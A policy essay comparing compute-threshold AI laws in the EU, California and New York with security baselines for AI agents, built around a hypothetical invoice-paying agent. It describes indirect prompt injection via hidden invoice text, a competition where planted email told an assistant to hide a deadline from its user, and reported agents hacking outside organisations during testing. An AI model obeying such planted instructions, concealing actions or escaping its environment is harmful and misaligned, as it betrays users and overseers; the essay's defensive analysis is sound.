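# Mandatory security baselines for AI agents as an alternative to capability thresholds

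## Two ways to decide when AI rules apply

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and accounts that let it take actions, often many in a row, without a person approving each one. The same model that answers questions in a chat window can become an agent when someone gives it an email account, a database login or a payment key.

Governments that want to make such systems safer must decide which organisations their rules bind, and when. Most laws on advanced AI do this with a capability trigger, a legal test that imposes duties once a model counts as powerful enough. The test can use measured abilities, but it usually relies on training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A trigger based on it is called a compute threshold, and laws in the EU, California and New York each contain one. The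 EU's is 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU threshold.

A security baseline is a minimum set of operational security controls that every covered organisation must keep in place, however capable its models are. Hospitals, card processors and electricity companies already work under baselines written for ordinary computer systems. Bills and guidance aimed at AI agents followed in 2026.

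The two approaches apply to different groups. A developer trains a model and a deployer runs it for some purpose, though one organisation may do both. A compute threshold binds a small number of developers and mostly leaves out the companies that rent their models. A baseline binds deployers, including those whose models are too small or too old to meet any threshold. Whether enforceable baselines could deliver more safety than capability thresholds depends on what the required controls prevent.

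### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture manufacturer runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent reads each PDF invoice that suppliers email, looks up the supplier and the matching purchase order in the company's database, and sends a payment through the bank's software interface. The manufacturer did not train the model and pays a developer for access to it. Four controls apply to the agent.

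Least privilege means giving a person, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. The agent's account can read the invoice mailbox and two database tables (the supplier register and the purchase orders), but it cannot change either table or open payroll. The payment service accepts a request only if the money goes to a bank account already in the supplier register, the amount is no more than the company still owes on the purchase order, and the total is under €10,000. A person must approve larger payments.

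Egress control means blocking outbound network connections except those on an approved list. The agent's machine can reach the mail server, the database, the bank and the model developer's servers, and a firewall blocks the rest of the internet.

An audit log records who or what took each action and when, and is protected from alteration. The mail server, the database and the payment service each log every request they receive from the agent, including those they reject, in a store that the agent's account cannot edit.

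An access review is a scheduled check of each account's permissions to remove any it no longer needs. The head of accounts reviews the agent's permissions once a quarter. For example, an engineer may have let the agent correct spelling mistakes in the supplier register during the pilot and then forgotten about it. The head of accounts would remove that permission at the next review.

The agent may misread €1,840.00 as €184,000. A fraudster may send an invoice with hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to replace a supplier's bank details, pay the new account and upload the supplier register to a website. This is called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model processes, and the model acts on them. The attack is "indirect" when, as here, the attacker never talks to the model but writes something it will later read. The agent's credentials,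 meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that prove its identity to other systems, may also leak to a thief.

| | The agent misreads an amount | An invoice hides instructions | A thief has the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Blocks the €184,000 payment; permits a mistaken payment that fits the purchase order | Blocks the new bank details and the payment to them; permits payment to a registered supplier for goods that never arrived | Blocks payroll and new payees; permits everything the agent itself could do, such as copying the supplier register |
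| Egress control | No effect | Blocks the upload to an unknown website; permits traffic to approved addresses | Can keep the agent's machine from sending credentials out; has no effect on a thief using another machine |
| Audit log | Blocks nothing; helps accountants trace the mistake | Blocks nothing; shows the rejected requests | Blocks nothing; can show logins from an unfamiliar place |
| Access review | Little effect | Has already removed the forgotten permission to edit the register | Removes credentials nobody needs, perhaps months late |

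The forgotten permission matters more than its place in the table suggests, because the agent could have used it to enter the fraudster's account in the register. A later payment to that account would have passed the payment service's checks. A limit on payments therefore works only if the ability to edit the list of payees is also limited. Egress control has a gap too, since an approved connection can carry the wrong data. For example, a hijacked agent could write confidential prices into the reference line of a payment to a supplier involved in the fraud.

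Harm that looks like ordinary work gets past all four controls. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public hacking competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built around such harm. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a planted message tells it to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack counted only if the assistant's final answer also gave the user no hint of it. The manufacturer's equivalent is an agent that pays for missing goods and reports nothing unusual. The log records the payment, but the paper notes that such logs are long and complex enough that people struggle to spot manipulation in them.

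### Why the controls have to sit outside the model

Rules written into the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer gives the model, cannot serve as the control because of how language models handle text. Such rules might tell the agent never to pay an unregistered account or never to follow instructions found in an invoice. They are easier to put in place than the measures above, and deployers should probably include them anyway.

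In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the problem with SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for decades attackers have typed SQL commands into web forms in the hope that the database would run them. Programmers can prevent this by marking the form's contents as data, which the database engine will then never execute. Language models have no equivalent marking. A model receives the deployer's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words it works with) and predicts what comes next. Training can make it more likely to favour the deployer's part of the sequence, but can't guarantee that it will. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy", which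 means a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 participants tried the trick about 272,000 times on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sending an invoice costs nothing, so a fraudster can try many times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fraudster who sent 50 invoices would have a 22% chance of getting through at least once against the most resistant model and a 99% chance against the least resistant. Real fraudsters would do worse, because the participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to provoke. The organisers describe their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

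Models have also improved since. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relays Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general test the success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed straight into the chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent processes, as in the invoice case. Choosing a model carefully therefore gives real protection. But a 2% success rate after 15 attempts is still too high for an agent with access to a bank account, and a baseline has to work for companies that pick their model on price.

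A simpler argument would hold even for a model that nobody could fool. A thief who has the payment key can send a payment request with a valid key directly to the bank's interface. The request never passes through the model, so the prompt's instructions about unregistered accounts have no effect.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that operators should assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and should check its output before anything executes. Companies do not reliably do this. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe break-in tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on two commercial agent products. Both products let agents run code with excessive privileges and open network access. One, an assistant for fixing software bugs, treated the user's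 request for help as consent to whatever the agent then did, even though the testers could hide instructions in a bug report where the agent would read them but a person would not see them. The company's existing monitoring missed malicious activity by this agent because the requests came from a trusted internal service. In the other product, the model identified code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. Two products are a small sample, but the testers recommend least privilege, outbound restrictions and agent-specific logging for all agent deployments. These are three of the four controls here; the testers do not mention the fourth, scheduled access reviews.

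Enforcement outside the model can be fast and use familiar methods. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of app permissions from Android phones. Each tool that an agent can call gets a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may touch, and a separate program enforces that list, adding an average of 0.6 milliseconds. Software can draft the lists, but people still need to check them. The team sent 96 drafts to the tools' own developers, and those who replied found 80.9% correct without changes. The team concedes that the lists cannot prevent an agent from misusing the access they allow.

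David C passes on a stricter rule of thumb: while a model is processing somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Taken literally, this would forbid the invoice agent, since a stranger who emails a PDF has no right to move the manufacturer's money. A designer could respond by splitting the job, so that the model reads the invoice and fills in a form with a supplier number, an order number and an amount, and ordinary software checks the form against the database and pays. This is safer, but the model does much less on its own, and deployers will face that trade-off under any strict baseline.

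### Means, outcomes and management

A legislator persuaded by these arguments must still decide how specific the controls should be. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. Technology-based rules prescribe means, such as particular equipment or steps. Performance-based rules set an outcome and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to identify its own hazards, write procedures to address them and keep those procedures up to date. For the invoice agent, a technology-based rule would require the manufacturer to block all unapproved outbound connections. A performance-based rule might fine the manufacturer for every supplier record that leaked. A management-based rule would require it to study what its agent could do wrong and produce a plan.

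The right type of rule depends, in their account, on whether the regulator can easily measure results and whether the regulated firms are alike and stay alike. Outcome rules work well where results are easy to measure. Where firms are alike, the regulator can pick a good method and impose it on everyone. Management rules suit cases where neither condition holds, as in food safety. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and processing plants differ too much for one set of instructions. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry firms to map their own production, find the points at which they could control contamination, set a limit for each and keep records. Management rules can also be very weak. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write a plan for using less of them, but not to carry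 it out.

Security outcomes are hard to measure because a break-in that never happened leaves no trace and a real one may go unnoticed for months. That mostly leaves rules about means and rules about management. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue firmly for management. They write that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules, which will miss the real risks and get in the way of useful inventions. They point out that management rules have worked in other fields, citing lower toxic air pollution in states that required prevention planning and fewer foodborne illnesses after management rules for food took effect.

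This is the main objection to a prescriptive baseline, and it is stronger against some rules than others. Coglianese and Crum's examples are self-driving cars, social media feeds and software that sorts job applicants, which differ in the model's task and the way it can fail. An invoice agent and a coding agent also differ in these ways, but both hold credentials, open network connections and leave records, and these parts of a computer system are much the same from one company to the next. Coglianese and Crum themselves accept targeted prescriptive rules where the right practice is plain enough.

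The objection still applies in part, though, because no statute can list the permissions every task needs, so somebody inside the firm has to work them out. Requirements for egress control and logging can be almost purely rules about means. Least privilege and access reviews require the firm to analyse its own operations, so they are partly management rules, and a lazy firm could declare every permission necessary.

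### The case for each, and four questions

The best argument for a capability trigger is that it applies to a model before other companies build on it. Many companies use the same few models, so interventions at training and release can reduce the risks of all those later uses. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports this rationale for governing models directly. A trigger can also address harms that no deployer's firewall can prevent, such as a model teaching a criminal to break into somebody else's network. Training compute is a convenient test because regulators can apply it early. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate it before training begins, that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning trade secrets, and that it rises with cost, so small firms escape the burden. Measured capabilities would track risk more closely, but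 they are harder to assess and available too late to serve as a first filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until governments can evaluate AI risks well themselves, and that a simple duty to register a model does little damage if the proxy is wrong.

Training compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for danger, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways a model can become more dangerous without crossing a training threshold. Its operator can let it compute for longer on each question. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model for a new purpose, typically with less than 1% of the original compute. The paper also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail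 to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler think this criticism misjudges the purpose of thresholds. In their view, a threshold should only identify models for further evaluation, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs.

The case for a baseline is that an agent does damage through its permissions, which do not depend on how much compute went into the model. Even a modest model with a payment key can empty an account. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to hijacking, and the model hijacked most often, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among the capable ones. A compute threshold would not have identified the agents that most needed protection. A baseline also does not require forecasting what next year's models will be able to do, and an auditor can already test a firewall rule. A baseline's weakness is that it restrains only organisations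 that comply, and only actions outside the permissions they grant.

A legislature can use both. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds more carefully than most, say that most requirements in a full regulatory framework should not depend on compute. The dispute is more about where lawmakers and regulators should focus their limited effort, and asking the same four questions about every regime, old or new, helps with that decision.

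1. Who is covered? The answer might be developers above a threshold, every deployer, or only those in a sensitive industry. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes yet another line, drawn by how far an agent acts on its own.
2. What is required? A rule can name specific controls, set an outcome or demand a plan, and a demand for "reasonable" security may amount to very little until a regulator or a court gives it content.
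3. Who checks? Under self-attestation an organisation declares its own compliance. Under certification an outside assessor confirms it. Some regimes send inspectors, and others wait for a breach.
4. What harm is prevented? For the invoice agent, a payment limit would have stopped the €184,000 mistake, while a log would only have helped someone to find it afterwards.

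## Laws triggered by model capability: the EU, California and New York

All three laws use a compute threshold to determine which developers they cover. Much of what those developers must do depends on safety documents they write themselves.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Systemic risk is the risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society, which could spread through the many products that use them.

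A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page allows regulators to judge this with benchmarks and other technical tools. It also presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Recital 112*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, sets the deadline at two weeks after the developer crosses the threshold or learns that a planned model will.

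The Act lets a developer contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the quality of the training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*).

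Developers can estimate where a model will fall with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

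Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU line. Doubling the parameters gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which triggers the presumption. A model trained on the same text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the line in California and New York. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion per token would need 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same text.

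The formula covers pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that the EU also counts later fine-tuning and the computation that generates synthetic training data. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that work after pre-training takes 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute. The 100-billion-parameter model's total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20%, which is over the threshold, and exactly at the threshold at 10%.

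artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further duties that a developer has once its model is in the class: to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Developers may show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with a chapter on safety and security. Before release, signatories write a framework that covers when they will evaluate a model, which risks they will look for and who is responsible. They must also judge whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.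 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way and can expect closer scrutiny.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets thresholds for training compute and revenue. *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliated companies, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

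Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

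The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and the legislature agreed to drop the ban and bring the act close to SB 53, including its compute and revenue tests. New York kept a shorter deadline than SB 53's for reporting incidents. It also created an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services,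 the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### From training compute to tested capability

Compute determines whether SB 53 applies, but a model's tested capabilities influence the safeguards that follow. In its framework, a large developer must define thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and describe the mitigations it will apply.

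The leading companies already had such thresholds in their voluntary frameworks. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives examples that concern AI systems doing AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that could make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, could not do the entry-level job, but thought it plausible that models with very effective supporting software were not far from the threshold.

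Developers choose the capability tests, run them and interpret the results. Making dangerous capabilities the legal trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for them, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. A developer cannot avoid a compute threshold by not running an evaluation, which is one reason to use compute for the first step.

### Security duties, incident reports and penalties

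The security rules in these laws mainly protect model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. The AI Act requires only an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but the Code of Practice lists measures for unreleased weights, such as encrypted storage and limits on who can access them.

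These duties resemble a security baseline for one valuable file, but they do not require the developer to restrict what its agents can reach. SB 53 comes closer by requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, but it does not specify any controls for doing so. It is a management-based rule in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own plan, which makes SB 53 stronger than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals but also gives the developer a reason to keep the plan vague.

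| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
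| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue risks a fine of up to $300 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California. California's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it fails to.

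The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 counts stolen weights or a loss of control over a model only if the result is death or injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophe. The only category that requires no harm is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's systems and injures nobody, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, would probably have to fit that last category before California required a report. The EU's Code is broader and requires a report of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

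### The Commission's first cases and the research exemption

The EU's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement and channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission can now demand model evaluations, restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer. It can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

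The first test of these powers concerns AI agents. In October 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because agents under test at both companies had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

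Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, since both happened during testing. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the Act's two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

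Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and wrote before the incidents, reads the exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, as covering only models built solely for scientific research. A model that the developer also intends to sell would not qualify. Pistillo compares the exemption with a similar one in the EU's chemicals law, which limits scientific research to less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. If courts accepted the comparison, a developer would struggle to describe a test as controlled after its agent had reached another company's servers.

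Article 2(8) is the harder obstacle for the Commission, because it covers work on commercial products too. Apollo Research, summarising Pistillo's memo, argues that this exemption ends once a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. One of the Act's recitals supports this view by treating a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service as having placed the model on the market. But the Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment, and Pistillo calls its coverage an open question. The definition of putting a system into service also refers to a company's own use "in the Union", so a company that tested its agent only in San Francisco could argue that it had not put the agent into service.

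The Commission could instead focus on the duty to assess risk. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Code calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger than treating an accidental escape as a "test in real-world conditions", since the companies had not planned a test. It still applies only if the model falls within the Act.

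SB 53 largely avoids this dispute because it explicitly mentions internal use. A baseline could also avoid it by applying whenever an organisation runs an agent with credentials or a network connection, whether or not the model is on sale. Legislators would still have to leave out a research exemption.

### How well compute works as a filter

A model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, but its abilities change less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Performance stayed close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then rose sharply. Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored. Either way, a regulator cannot tell from a FLOP count which dangerous tasks a model can complete. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that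 no research identifies 10²⁶ FLOP as the point where catastrophic risk becomes likely. Supporters of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, chose that figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. The law journal article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace has held since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, performance that then took 10²⁵ FLOP now takes about 10²⁴, so an efficient developer can reach it while staying well below the threshold. The largest training runs were also growing four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. At that rate they would now be 30 to 55 times larger than when the EU adopted the Act, and more and more models above the threshold would no longer be at the frontier. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficiently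 trained models, but also more of those behind the frontier.

Thresholds based on training compute don't count computation at the time of use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better when it can work on a problem for longer before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also point to systems that run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel. Each of those models may fall below a threshold, however capable the group is.

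Which computation should count toward a threshold is also debatable. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include failed training runs, or the computation an older model uses to find a better design for a new one. They warn that jurisdictions could answer differently, and some already do. The EU counts the generation of synthetic data, while SB 53 does not mention it. A developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the counting method that keeps its total low.

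Transformer's 2024 piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. It adds that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive, especially for start-ups, and mostly wasted on models that could not plausibly be dangerous. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, provide no information until after release. To deal with o1, Transformer suggests counting more kinds of computation, or adding a clause for models with similar capabilities, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge".

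This is a good argument for having a filter. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a capable model that used little training compute, so the threshold does not have to catch everything. SB 53 gives no official that power, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is not covered, however dangerous tests show it to be.

Defenders also say that governments can update thresholds. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 requires the Commission to make them when necessary. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to simplify it, but the consolidated text from that month still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can't make the changes itself. Neither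 government has yet used its power to change its threshold.

Raising or lowering these thresholds would not extend them to ordinary deployers such as the furniture manufacturer, though the AI Act has separate rules on logging and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. California's legislature acknowledged part of the gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

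### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep the focus on large developers but use a company's spending, rather than its models, as the trigger. Their sample law covers any organisation that spends, or plans to spend, more than an illustrative $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They argue that legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and that the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

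They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer's risks also depend on more than any single model. A foreign government might steal the design of a new training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or the developer might use several models together in a way that is more dangerous than any of them alone. Rules for the whole company could address all of these risks.

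SB 53 partly regulates the company rather than the model, through a revenue test and a framework that covers internal governance. But it applies only to companies that train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it keeps the weaknesses of a compute threshold. A spending test would cover a rich developer that had found a way to build dangerous models cheaply. It would also have covered OpenAI and Anthropic before the summer's incidents, without anyone having to classify the models being tested. Whether it would have prevented those incidents depends on the duties attached to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention possible duties but don't endorse any.

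Ball and Ramakrishnan are much more sceptical of rules for the organisations that use AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and users of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. The bill defined those decisions so broadly that a firm might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the post. They also argue that users can seldom detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, let alone correct it.

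These objections apply less to a security baseline than they did to HB 1709. The manufacturer has to know which accounts its invoice agent can use and which addresses it can reach, but it does not have to predict the agent's effect on society or find out what the model learned in training. Restrictions on that access work whether a bad payment comes from a hidden flaw in the model or a fraudulent invoice. The objection about cost is harder to answer, because a baseline puts a burden on every business that runs an agent, including many with no security staff. A compute threshold puts a larger burden on only a few very rich companies.

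## Health and personal data: the HIPAA Security Rule and GDPR Article 32

Lawmakers who wrote security rules for health and personal data also worried about the cost to small organisations, so they made the rules flexible. Under the HIPAA Security Rule, an organisation can leave out some controls if it can justify doing so. GDPR Article 32 names very few controls and requires security "appropriate" to the risk. Both give organisations more choice than the prescriptive lists for card payments and New York's financial firms.

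### HIPAA's "required" and "addressable" controls

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Security Rule in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and "business associates", which are contractors that handle patient data for any of these.

*Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, in the government's online eCFR, divides the HIPAA Security Rule's detailed controls into "required" and "addressable". Organisations must implement every required control. They must assess whether each addressable control is reasonable and appropriate in their setting, considering their size and technology, the cost and the risk. If it is, they must implement it. If not, they must write down why and, if an equivalent alternative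 is reasonable, adopt it.

Encryption, for example, is addressable. A two-doctor clinic with an old X-ray machine that cannot encrypt its images could document the problem, disconnect the machine from the network and lock the room. That seems sensible, but the clinic makes the judgement itself and doesn't need anyone's approval.

The HIPAA Security Rule includes three of the four controls in the invoice example in some form, but doesn't mention egress control. Systems that hold patient data must give access only to "those persons or software programs" with access rights, so a rule from 2003 already covers an AI agent's account. Organisations must also record and examine activity on these systems and regularly review the records. Procedures for granting, reviewing and changing access are addressable, and the rule sets no interval for the reviews.

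A required risk analysis is meant to fill such gaps. Each organisation must make an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to its patient data and then reduce them to a reasonable level. A hospital that identified its agent's open internet connection as a serious risk would have to reduce that risk. But this is a management-based rule, like SB 53, so a hospital that does the analysis badly may never notice the open connection.

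### GDPR's duty of "appropriate" security

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept its own version after Brexit. GDPR covers far more organisations than HIPAA does. It applies to the furniture manufacturer once its supplier register includes a named person.

*Article 32 Security of processing*, in the current UK text, requires organisations to choose security measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, what they do with the data, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article lists encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing of security measures, but these apply only "as appropriate". It does not specifically cover least privilege, outbound connections or logs.

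The final paragraph of Article 32 fits agents poorly. It requires an organisation to take steps to ensure that any "natural person" with access to personal data uses it only on the organisation's instructions. An AI agent is not a natural person, so the paragraph does not apply to an agent that follows a stranger's instructions hidden in an invoice. Article 32's general security duty still applies, because the agent is part of the system that handles the data. The manufacturer would have to work out what that duty means for an invoice agent, and might not learn whether the regulator agreed until after a breach.

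### Few audits, and penalties after the event

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA. It can investigate complaints and breaches, and the law requires it to conduct periodic audits. According to HHS, the office audited 166 healthcare providers, insurers and clearinghouses and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017.

Those audits assessed only 8 of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules, according to *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, a November 2024 review by the HHS inspector general. Only two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and both were administrative, so the auditors did not test whether an organisation limited access to patient data or kept logs. Healthcare Innovation's *OIG* reports that the inspector general concluded OCR's oversight of the programme was not effective at improving cybersecurity.

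OCR's 2020 report on these limited audits found that only 14% of audited healthcare providers and insurers, and 17% of audited business associates, were substantially meeting the duty to analyse their risks. Risk analysis was a required control, so these organisations could not argue that it was unsuitable for them.

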